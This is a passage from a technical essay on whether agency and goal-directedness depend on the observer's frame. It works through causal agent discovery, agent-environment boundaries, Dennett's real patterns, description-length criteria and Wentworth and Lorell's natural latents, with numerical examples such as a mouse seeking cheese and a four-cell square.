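The source of an action is just as hard to identify. A wall that collapses under a wrecking ball moves, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, but its energy came from its food. What counts as the source depends on how far back one traces the causes and which ones one lists.

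It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20° might have the goal of outputting 20°, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem takes a mathematical form in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward a system is maximizing from its behaviour. If every outcome earns zero reward, every course of action earns the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. The zero reward therefore fits the behaviour of a chess champion, a beginner and a rock equally well. Researchers exclude it by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or Daniel Dennett's proposal to attribute goals where doing so is useful. Abel and colleagues point out that this principle comes from the researcher, not from the behaviour.

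Adaptation raises a similar problem. A thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It adapts if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change, because the same temperature always produces the same output.

From these four claims Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame. The conclusion follows if observers can combine the four commitments freely, which the essay seems to take for granted. Without that assumption, a system could count as goal-directed only in frames where it did not count as adaptive. Both conditions would then vary from frame to frame, yet the system would lack agency in all of them. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

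### Finding agents in a causal model

The claim about the source of action rests on a method for detecting agents by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, since it would not change if the pipe were wider.

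Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It steps left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. A mouse that steps right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that steps left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes the cheese's placement so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse learns this, the two probabilities swap and the mouse starts to step left.

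The model contains the mouse's step, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time while holding the others fixed, and watches for a response. The decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese.

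The experimenter cuts causal links to find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so position matters only as a means to the cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so the mouse's response to it cannot be for the sake of something else. That response also disappears if the mouse's step no longer affects where it ends up, so the mouse was responding because of what its step could achieve. The algorithm therefore labels the step a decision and the cheese its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose what is best for them.

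The proof starts from a given list of variables, and a different list can change which variables are labelled as decisions and goals. In another of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the readings are either correct or not. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale, so the algorithm labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. A second modeller leaves out the blueprint. Changing the scale now changes which thermometer gets built, so the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. If a third modeller leaves out the readings, the blueprint is a decision whose goal is a particular kind of thermometer. If a fourth included only the thermometer, its mechanism would have no other mechanism to respond to,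 so the algorithm would find no agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm also depends on a detail of notation. The algorithm finds an agent in a model like the mouse's if the mechanism variables appear explicitly, and none if they don't, although the two models are essentially the same. To fix this, the paper defines goal-directedness as a matter of degree, using ordinary causal models without separate mechanism variables. So at least some of the dependence on the frame comes from the measuring method, and a better method can remove it.

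### Where the agent ends

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps switching as before, so it is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy usually stays fixed.

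*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where one draws the boundary between agent and environment can change what counts as optimal behaviour. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before using it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and the program runs identically either way.

In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a player chooses between two doors. Behind each door is a lamp that is either red or green. The first lamp is red nine times in ten, and the second is red six times in ten. The player then presses a red or a green button and scores a point if the button matches the lamp. The player can see the lamp only through a camera that shows red and green as the same colour.

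If the camera belongs to the environment, the agent gets no information about colour. Its best policy is to take the first door and press red, which earns 0.9 points on average. If the camera belongs to the agent, the environment includes a coloured lamp, and the best policy is to take any door and press the matching button, which always earns the point. A player who takes the first door and presses red is optimal under the first boundary, but under the second averages 0.1 points less than the best policy.

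The boundary does not affect how many points the player earns, so anyone can average the machine's scores over a thousand games without deciding where the machine ends. Jiang notes that the expected return of any fixed policy is the same under every boundary, and that only the comparison with the best possible policy varies.

The guarantees that theorists prove about learning programs also often vary with the choice of boundary. In one problem with a single available action, where the program cannot choose badly, the standard analysis guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under one boundary and −0.5 under another. Jiang gives an alternative analysis that guarantees 0.5 under both and states its assumptions only in terms of averages over distinctions the program can make.

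A badly chosen boundary can also do practical harm. An expert who sees the lamp's colour has no reason to prefer the first door, so a colour-blind pupil who copies the expert may learn to take the second door and lose points. Jiang proves that demonstrations by a policy that is optimal under the wrong boundary can be completely useless to a learner.

### Relative without being arbitrary

Abel and colleagues say that the commitments in a frame are arbitrary as well as necessary. These are separate claims, as velocity shows. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and about 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is the passenger's real speed, and anyone may use either. But anyone who knows one figure and the train's speed can calculate the other by a rule that nobody chose. Observers on the train and on the ground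 also agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car.

Jiang's result resembles this, since the optimal policy changes with the boundary and the score does not. The thermometer example also has a conversion rule. If a modeller leaves out a goal, its direct causes in the model become goals, and if they leave out a decision, its direct effects become decisions. Someone with the full model can therefore predict what modellers who leave something out will find. This rule works in only one direction, unlike the rule for velocities, because the modeller who left out the blueprint can't recover it from what remains.

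A verdict can also be wrong within a frame. Kenton and colleagues discuss a program in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor follows the critic's advice. A detailed model contains two agents, because the actor pursues a high rating from the critic and the critic pursues accuracy. A coarser model contains only one. They accept both models as accurate but reject a third diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the program isn't trying to influence its reward.

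Whether a system adapts looks more like an incompletely specified question than a free choice. The thermostat's output varies with the temperature, but its switching rule doesn't change with experience, and both facts are the same for every observer. Abel and colleagues themselves quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh as saying that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Once we say what that something is, little remains to disagree about.

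Goals are the hardest case, because no known rule converts the verdict of someone who attributes goals to rocks into the verdict of someone who doesn't. Experiments can still narrow the choice of goals, and Abel and colleagues accept that behaviour leaves the reward undetermined only when nobody intervenes. For example, if a chess player who values pennies refuses a penny to lose, the other outcomes can't all be worth nothing to that player. No payment changes what a rock does, which suggests that rewards have nothing to do with its behaviour. But such experiments need variables to intervene on, so identifying goals depends partly on choosing variables.

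Abel and colleagues' argument supports the conclusion that a system's behaviour alone doesn't determine the frame. It doesn't show that there is no reason to favour one frame over another, which would make a description padded with ten idle bits as good as any other. Abel and colleagues don't seem to believe this stronger claim, since they end by asking which principles for selecting frames are defensible.

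### What could narrow the choice

One way to narrow the choice is to derive part of the frame from the rest. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) derives boundaries from a system's dynamics by looking for patterns in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. For example, if two patches each take a certain form one time in ten, they would both do so one time in a hundred if they were independent. If they both do so one time in twenty, the combination is five times as likely as it would be under independence. Biehl considers every way of dividing a pattern and scores it by the weakest connection between the parts, so a single loosely attached piece lowers the score of the whole. Both soap bubbles and organisms pass this test, the definition leaves out goals, and the calculation is impractical for large systems. But once the variables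 are given, the method determines the boundary, so the commitments may be less independent than the argument from four claims to one conclusion requires.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a small simulated world to show that measured control depends on the chosen frame. It measures control as the number of bits that an agent's choice of actions can convey to the later state of its surroundings. In one test, the surroundings change according to a fixed timetable. A modeller who mistakes the timetable for the agent's choice measures 1 bit of control, while the correct model gives 0. Such results all depend on the chosen variables and time horizon, but Tsiokos denies that the observer introduces this dependence arbitrarily, because those choices specify the level that the claim is about.

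Tsiokos also tests whether a coarse description picks out stable objects. For each coarse state, Tsiokos randomizes the hidden details, runs the system forward for a fixed time, and records which coarse state most often results, then checks whether that resulting state usually leads back to itself. Every state failed in a world without self-repair, and none failed in a world with it. Because the test doesn't refer to goals or control, it can help judge a set of variables without assuming the verdict. However, its result depends on the time horizon and on how the system behaves during that time.

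In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) proposes conditions for agency in biology that researchers could test at stated timescales. In this theory, the most open-ended systems rebuild the variables and norms that define their future survival. If so, no fixed list of variables would work for such a system's whole history. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a defence of agency in biology, compares agency to phase transitions, which are real even though they arise from interactions between molecules. A single molecule neither boils nor freezes, so a property can appear only in a large-scale description and still not be the observer's invention.

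In *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?*, Wentworth accepts that agency is in some sense subjective and asks why people agree about it so often. Crab-like bodies evolved separately in several lineages, so their similarity needs explaining. Likewise, nearly everyone treats humans as agents and rocks as non-agents, and people who disagree about a doubtful case often accept the same kinds of evidence. Wentworth suspects that such agreement usually reflects a structure in the world that is useful to recognize whatever people's goals are. Shared upbringing could also explain some of it. One reader replied that disagreement would not prove subjectivity, since people once argued over whether heat was a motion, a gas or a liquid.

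Natural abstractions are one candidate for that structure, and so for the selection principle that Abel and colleagues leave open, at least for choosing variables. Suppose a factory makes thousands of thermometers from one blueprint. An observer could learn the spacing of the marks and the size of the bulb from any of them, so the design is information that repeats in many places. A rule that selects such information would keep the design as a variable, even for an observer who had never heard of blueprints, and would discard the scratches on a particular thermometer. The modeller who left out the blueprint would therefore have omitted a required variable. If the workshop had made a single thermometer and burned the blueprint, the design would not repeat, and the rule might select the description without it. Which modeller had the right variables would then depend on how many thermometers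 there were, not on what either modeller cared about.

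## The view that the most useful or shortest description decides

Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as another possible principle for selecting a frame. A more exact version is to choose the description that predicts best for its length. This principle grew out of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between ways of predicting what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it would do, given its beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives the example of throwing a brick at someone. Anybody can predict from the intentional stance that the person will duck. Predicting this from the physical stance would require tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the chemical signals from nerve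 to nerve, which is hopeless in practice.

### When a pattern is real

Dennett uses pictures made of 900 dots to explain in what sense these beliefs and desires exist. A simple program prints five black bars on a white background and then adds random errors. One can transmit any such picture by stating the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits and which Dennett calls the bit map. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone has found that description.

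If one dot in a hundred is wrong, a short statement of the bars and a list of the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, is enough to describe the image. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list takes about 2,250 bits, far more than the 900-bit bit map, but a more efficient code needs only about 730. The bars are therefore still a real pattern, although listing the exceptions doesn't show it. If half the dots are wrong, knowing the bars no longer shortens the description.

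Dennett calls this position mild realism. Beliefs and goals need not match separate structures in the brain, but they are more than a shared habit of speech, because people who bet on them do better than chance. He contrasts them with the patterns astrologers see, and remarks that people have got rich by selling those patterns to others but never by betting on them.

Two observers can both win such bets while using different patterns. In Dennett's example, Jones predicts the dots from the plain bars and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in the errors and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only one time in twenty. Jones may still earn more, because the simpler rule leaves time for more bets. Dennett extends the point to two people who interpret the same woman's beliefs and desires. Both may predict her well for many years and yet disagree about a momentous decision.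 Dennett holds that no deeper fact need settle which of them has described her real beliefs, so the choice of pattern is up to the observer.

So a pattern can be real without being the right one for judging optimization. The ten idle bits that made a four-state cycle look like an optimizer also follow a real pattern, since "all zeros after the first step" is much shorter than a record of every bit at every step. Choosing one description by its length and predictive success requires a rule for weighing the two against each other.

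### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, let Bayes' rule make the trade. They treat the two stances as rival hypotheses about a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that connects inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually chooses the actions that serve it best. If both hypotheses start with equal probability, then

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

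Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or rules, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. An efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits to describe an event of probability p, so the hypothesis that makes the behaviour more probable also gives it a shorter description.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A neural network that plays Go is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than its mechanical description, which is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its switching rule and its supposed goal are about equally simple to state.

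Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is described as a device, each move depends on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead. If it is described as an agent, its possible goals are the four balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path took 26 bits to describe as a device's and 54 as an agent's, which makes the odds nearly 300 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, its path took 26 bits as a device's and 16 as an agent's, which makes the odds about 940 to one in favour of an agent.

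In another trial the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing this path took 93 bits under the device hypothesis, 133 under the hypothesis of an agent with one fixed goal, and 44 if the agent could change its goal. Whether the path counted as the work of a device or an agent therefore depended on which kinds of agent the researchers included. The formula allows only these two possibilities, so it gave purely random moves a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, although neither hypothesis explained them well.

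### How well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* compares a goal with blind chance instead of with a list of mechanical rules. For a single decision its score is

score = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log₂ P_β(action) − log₂(1 / number of actions)]

Here P_β(action) is proportional to e^(β × the action's expected utility), where β represents competence. When β is zero, the predicted agent acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. The formula uses these probabilities because they are the most random that achieve a given expected utility, so using them requires no assumptions about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The score for a series of decisions is the sum of the scores for each decision.

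Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it four times in five. The best choice of β predicts that frequency, while chance predicts one time in two. The score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and so does one that always runs away, because β may be negative.

The paper also measured the best possible behaviour in a small grid while widening the target from one square to four. The score for reaching the target fell because success became less remarkable, but a search over all goals a small neural network could represent still found a high score. The system was heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the goal the researchers had set.

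The paper warns that the score depends heavily on the variables. Anything that behaves deterministically, including a rock, gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions. Measuring goals only over other variables avoids this. The paper also proves that if nearby variables screen off a distant one from the decisions, the score for goals about the distant variable can't exceed the score for goals about the nearby ones. For example, a system that is goal-directed about next week must be at least as goal-directed about tomorrow. The score therefore can't determine how far from the system the variables should be, because someone who chose them by looking for the highest score would move closer and closer to the system and end at its own actions, where a rock scores as high as anything else.

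### Short descriptions of the world

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth connects goals and description length in another way. Pursuing a goal shortens the description of the world's state under a code fixed beforehand. For example, a code might give short codewords to states that contain a house and long ones to states that contain only piles of lumber. Building a house then shortens the description.

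Any utility function over finitely many outcomes can be turned into such a code. Let u(x) be the utility of outcome x, and give each outcome the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The best code for these probabilities gives outcome x a length of

log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Z is the same whatever anyone does, so the average length is a constant minus the average utility, and raising either one lowers the other by the same amount.

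With utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the powers of two are 8, 4, 2 and 1, which sum to Z = 15. The probabilities are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the code lengths are about 0.9, 1.9, 2.9 and 3.9 bits. An action that makes the second-best outcome certain has an average utility of 2 and an average length of 1.9 bits. A gamble with even chances of the best and worst outcomes has an average utility of 1.5 and an average length of 2.4 bits. The certain outcome is therefore better on both measures, with a utility 0.5 higher and a length 0.5 bits shorter. Doubling every utility changes the code lengths to about 0.4, 2.4, 4.4 and 6.4 bits but doesn't change any preference.

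The equivalence doesn't choose a description, because it applies only after someone has chosen the outcomes and the code. Somebody could choose a code that uses 1 bit for ten zeros and about 11 bits for any other ten-bit string. The description of the idle bits would then shrink from about 11 bits to 1 in a single step, and they would look like a system that optimizes for zeros.

Wentworth next splits the average length into two parts, the entropy of the outcome and the KL divergence of the actual distribution from q. The gamble has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 1.4 bits, while the certain outcome has 0 and 1.9. By divergence alone, the gamble brings the world closer to the target, even though it is the worse action. Wentworth points out that adding variables can hold the entropy fixed. Suppose the coin that decides the gamble is tossed in either case, and we include it in the description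 but let the code treat heads and tails alike. The entropy is now 1 bit for both actions, and the divergence is 2.4 bits for the gamble and 1.9 for the certain outcome. Adding a coin that nobody cares about has reversed which action comes closer to the target, though the gamble is still the worse action.

### Occam's razor and its constant

The hope that Occam's razor would bring any two observers' verdicts to within a constant of each other rests on a theorem about the shortest computer program that produces given data. A program written in one language can run in another with a translator added, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. That length doesn't depend on the amount of data.

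For a small system, the constant difference between languages can be larger than the descriptions themselves. Suppose one language takes 40 bits to describe a thermostat as an agent and 50 to describe it as a device. A second language has no short way to express "do whatever best achieves the goal", so the agent description takes 200 bits more, while the device description still takes 50. An observer who chooses the shorter description would call the thermostat an agent in the first language and a device in the second. Those 200 bits would not matter if one description saved 100,000 bits. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that the constant can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

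Watching the system for longer may not help either. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the device hypotheses include every possible program, they include one that takes a goal and computes the best actions. Describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing it as an agent, however long it has behaved like one. That number is the length of the program, which depends on the language.

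Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. The penalty would not count agents' planning, so everything might look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of an agent's goal twice, which is close to adjusting the rule until the verdicts look right.

Armstrong and Mindermann found a different difficulty, which remains even when the variables are settled and the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function, which ranks outcomes, and a planner, which turns any reward function into actions and contains all the person's skill and bias. Many such pairs produce the same behaviour, and one might expect the simplest pair to be the true one.

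However, any pair that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Three absurd pairs come close to that minimum. In the first, the planner ignores rewards and always produces this behaviour, and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the person is rewarded for doing exactly what they do and always takes the largest immediate reward. In the third, the person is punished for everything they do and always seeks the largest immediate punishment. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is longer than any of these. Even if it were as short, putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner would produce an account that fits the same behaviour and is almost no longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person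 who seeks happiness fairly well from one who seeks misery and is correspondingly bad at getting it.

The absurd pairs also differ on whether the person optimizes at all, since the first describes someone with no goals and the second describes someone who perfectly optimizes their own actions. People often agree about each other's aims, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that come from neither behaviour nor simplicity. However, their result is about goals, so a preference for short descriptions might still be a good way to choose variables.

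### Prediction and distance

If the 'best' description is the one most useful for prediction, it depends on what is being predicted. Dennett borrows the example of a bird that tracks insects one at a time and an anteater that averages over a whole patch of ants. Each uses variables that suit its way of feeding. Similarly, someone who wants to predict when two molecules in a box of gas will next collide needs their positions and velocities, while someone who wants to predict the reading of a thermometer across the room needs the temperature. The usefulness rule gives these two people different descriptions, but the natural abstraction hypothesis would give them the same one, because its variables depend only on what information reaches distant places, whatever anyone wants to know.

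Requiring the best possible prediction removes some of the freedom. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that the problem is easier if a model has to reproduce only a signal's statistics, not every random detail. A known technique then builds a minimal model with all the predictive power that the signal allows. Jones would have to adopt Brown's pattern, even if it was tedious to use. But somebody must still choose the signal, and a minimal model of every molecule in the box would not be a model of its temperature.

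The two rules can also disagree about a pattern that is sealed off from its surroundings. A picture of five black bars in a sealed, insulated box is as compressible as the same picture on a wall, so it is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but it leaves almost no trace outside the box.

The shortest description and the natural abstraction should agree when an observer has to describe many distant things at once. Suppose a thousand computers in different cities each store the same random 100-bit key, followed by 100 random bits of their own. Listing every bit takes 200,000 bits. Writing the key once and the other bits separately takes about 100,100, so the shortest description treats the key as a variable that all the computers share. The key is also the only information about any one computer that an observer could recover from the others. Because sharing the key saves nearly 100,000 bits,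 two observers would need very different description languages to disagree about whether to do it. An observer describing only one computer would see 200 random bits and have no reason to separate the first hundred from the rest.

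## Whether the summaries are unique, and what must be agreed first

Two people studying the thousand computers that share a 100-bit key might record what the machines have in common in different ways. One might write down the key, and the other might keep a full copy of one machine's memory and look up the key when needed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when an observer can be sure of calculating her own variable from another observer's, whatever that variable is. Their theorems come closer than anything else in the theory of natural abstractions to making a description independent of the observer, because the observers need not share any concepts, though they must make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts.

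### Mediation and redundancy

The parts are pieces of the observed world, such as two computers, two chunks of gas or two moments in a machine's history. An observer explains what the parts have in common with a hidden variable, which Wentworth and Lorell call a latent. They state two conditions that a latent can meet.

A latent meets the condition of mediation if the parts are statistically independent for anyone who knows it. The rolls of a biased die are related, since a run of sixes makes another six more likely. But someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones, so the bias mediates between the rolls. For two parts X₁ and X₂ and a latent Λ, the condition is

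P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent meets the condition of redundancy if each part on its own determines it. The colour of a bicycle is an example, because almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it. In symbols, there must be two functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent meets both conditions, as the key shared by the thousand computers does. Each machine contains the whole key, and given the key, the other bits in one machine carry no information about those in another. The first 50 bits of the key are redundant but don't mediate, because the machines also share the other 50. The complete memory of one machine mediates but isn't redundant, because no other machine contains its private bits. A natural latent therefore includes everything the parts share, because it mediates, and nothing else, because it is redundant.

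### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if M mediates between two parts and R is redundant over the same parts, then M determines R. Intuitively, information can get from one part to the other only through M. Since R is present in both parts, it must have come through M, so anyone who knows M can work out R.

In the exact case, a little algebra confirms this. Take any value m of the mediator and any value a of the redundant variable. R equals a exactly when f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal a, so

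P(R = a | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = a and f₂(X₂) = a | m)

Given m, the parts are independent, so the right-hand side is a product of two probabilities. Each of them is just P(R = a | m), which gives

P(R = a | m) = P(R = a | m)²

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. So anyone who knows m knows for certain whether R equals a, for every value a. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for conditions that hold only approximately.

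A natural latent can play either role in this proof. Because it is redundant, every other mediator over the same parts determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable, because as a mediator it determines all the others. If two observers each have a natural latent over the same parts, each latent determines the other, so the two count as the same description, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

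### Translation between strangers

The paper's other main theorem concerns two observers, Alice and Bob, who each have a latent that mediates between the same two parts. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, even though she doesn't know what his is. If hers is natural, she has that guarantee, because every mediator, including Bob's, determines a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell also show that no other kind of latent gives a guarantee that covers every possible Bob. Bob could use all of the first part, X₁, as his latent, since someone who knows all of X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. He could also use all of the second part, X₂. The guarantee must cover both cases, so X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine Alice's latent, which is the redundancy condition.

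They apply the result to changes of scientific theory. A physicist who defines temperature as a natural latent over chunks of gas can be sure that a later theory will determine temperature too, however strange its basic quantities are, as long as it makes the same predictions about the chunks and accounts for everything they have in common.

The guarantee has two limits. Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's, and the theorem doesn't show that he will separate out the part that matches. If he keeps a copy of one machine's memory, he may never notice that the first hundred bits are special. Wentworth and Lorell give plausible reasons to expect him to notice, but these are informal and not part of the proof. A mind that has to predict one part from another through a narrow channel has reason to send only the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single input has reason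 to track what is redundant.

The other weakness is that one variable can "determine" another even when computing the second from the first is practically impossible. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob stores temperatures only after passing them through such a function, his variable still carries all the information in Alice's, but she can't read any of it. This may not matter much for finding a privileged description, since the question there is whether there is one set of facts to use, but it would matter a great deal to someone hoping to find those facts inside a machine.

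### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of states of the two parts. They may disagree about anything else. The assumption is reasonable for observers who have watched many boxes of gas, because enough data will make their predictions converge even if they began with different concepts.

It does rule out some pairs of observers. Suppose Bob has measured the temperature of this box and Alice hasn't. For Alice the two chunks are related, because if one is warm, the other probably is too. For Bob they are already independent, so his natural latent is a constant, which carries no information. Neither has made a mistake. Someone who could follow every molecule would also disagree with Alice, because they could trace connections between the chunks back to old collisions, and the temperature would no longer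 mediate. Natural latents are therefore the same for observers with the same evidence and similar powers of prediction. This condition is allowed because it doesn't mention concepts.

The theorem also assumes that Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts have in common. If Bob uses a rule of thumb that leaves some of the connection between the parts unexplained, Alice has no guarantee.

The remaining assumption is that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this crucial. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but their mathematics doesn't require it, and they don't offer a rule for making the division.

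### When a natural latent exists

Many sets of parts have no natural latent. In the exact case, two parts have one only if some quantity calculated from the first always equals some quantity calculated from the second, and the parts are independent given that quantity.

When the parts have finitely many states, a mechanical test can check for a natural latent. The states of the first part go in one column and those of the second in another, with a line between any two that can occur together. These lines join the states into clusters. Each part alone reveals which cluster the system is in, and no finer detail can be recovered from each part separately. The cluster is therefore the only candidate, and it is the natural latent if the parts are independent within every cluster.

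Suppose the informant who names the colour of a card is wrong one time in four. Either colour can then go with either report, so the lines connecting possible pairs join everything into a single cluster. The only redundant variable is a constant, which can't explain why the card and the report tend to match, so this pair has no exact natural latent. The same would be true if the informant were wrong one time in a million. Since nearly everything in the physical world is a little noisy, nearly all the interesting natural latents are approximate.

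Temperature is the standard example. A cubic millimetre of air contains more than 10¹⁶ molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within about one part in a hundred million. Any two such chunks of a gas at equilibrium therefore give almost the same temperature. Because collisions quickly scramble the details, chunks that are not too close together are also very nearly independent given the temperature. Both conditions hold, so temperature is an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

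The size of the parts matters because each part must determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500, because either batch gives a good estimate of the bias and the batches are independent given the bias. If each roll were a separate part, the first condition would fail, because a single roll gives very little information about the bias. Similarly, a single molecule gives very little information about the temperature of a gas.

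### What relabelling and padding no longer change

Once the parts are fixed, several of the choices that caused problems for optimizer verdicts no longer matter. Alice can rename the states of the first part, for example by listing the molecules in a different order or encrypting the whole record, as long as different states keep different names. The two conditions concern only what is independent of what and what determines what, and renaming changes neither. She can also divide one state into ten variants, as the second observer did with the inferior outcomes in Yudkowsky's measure. The latent stays the same if the variants carry no information about the other part.

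The natural latent also leaves out the ten idle bits. Suppose the parts are the starting state of the padded four-state cycle and the state one step later. Each of the four later states can follow 1,024 of the 4,096 starting states, which all have the same position in the cycle and differ only in their idle bits. The test therefore gives four clusters, each with a single later state. A part with only one possible state is independent of everything, so the clusters pass, and the natural latent is the position in the cycle, which is 2 bits however many idle bits we add.

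This is a good reply to the dummy-variable objection. Padding the description changes the number of states but not the latent, so the padding wouldn't affect a verdict that used only the latent. The reply works even for ten physical memory cells with a circuit that clears them, a case that Flint's insistence on physical configurations did not exclude. Spare bits that nobody touches would join the latent, since the start and the end would both contain them. But a bit that never changes doesn't narrow, so it can't create the appearance of optimization.

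### Four cells

All of this takes the division into parts as given. The following small system shows how much depends on it. Four memory cells form a square. The two bits u and v are independent tosses of a fair coin, and the cells hold

u v

u v

Number the cells 1 and 2 along the top row and 3 and 4 along the bottom.

| Parts | What they hold | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Top row (1, 2) and bottom row (3, 4) | u, v and u, v | Both bits |
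| Left column (1, 3) and right column (2, 4) | u, u and v, v | A constant |
| Cell 1 and the other three | u and v, u, v | The bit u |
| Four separate cells | u and v and u and v | None |

If the parts are the rows, each row reveals both bits and nothing else connects the rows, so the latent carries 2 bits. If the parts are the columns, the left column holds only u and the right column holds only v. Since u and v are independent, the columns share no information and the latent carries 0 bits.

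With four separate parts, a redundant variable would have to be a function of cell 1 alone, which holds only u, and also of cell 2 alone, which holds only v. Only a constant meets both conditions. But a constant doesn't explain why cells 1 and 3 always match, so no natural latent exists.

Observers who use these different divisions agree about every probability in the system. The uniqueness theorem still holds, because it compares latents over the same parts, but for that reason it doesn't help two people who cut the square in different directions.

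### A heated room

A room with a thermostat fills the four cells in this way. Suppose the air starts at 10°C or 30°C, the thermostat is set to 18°C or 22°C, and all four combinations are equally likely. The thermostat can both heat and cool, so a few hours later the air is at the setpoint whatever its starting temperature. Let the top row of the square be the north half of the room and the bottom row the south half, and let the left column be the start and the right column the end. Then u is the starting temperature and v is the setpoint.

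Suppose first that the parts are the start and the end. If we describe only the air, the two moments have nothing in common, just like the two columns. A fuller description includes the dial, which shows the setpoint at both moments. The start and the end now each determine the setpoint, and once we know the setpoint, the starting temperature doesn't help us predict the final state. The natural latent is therefore the setpoint. It doesn't include the starting temperature, because the thermostat has erased that information.

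Now suppose the parts are the two halves of the room at a single moment. The natural latent is the temperature of the air, because it can be determined from either half and, once it is known, the motion of the molecules in one half gives no further information about the motion in the other.

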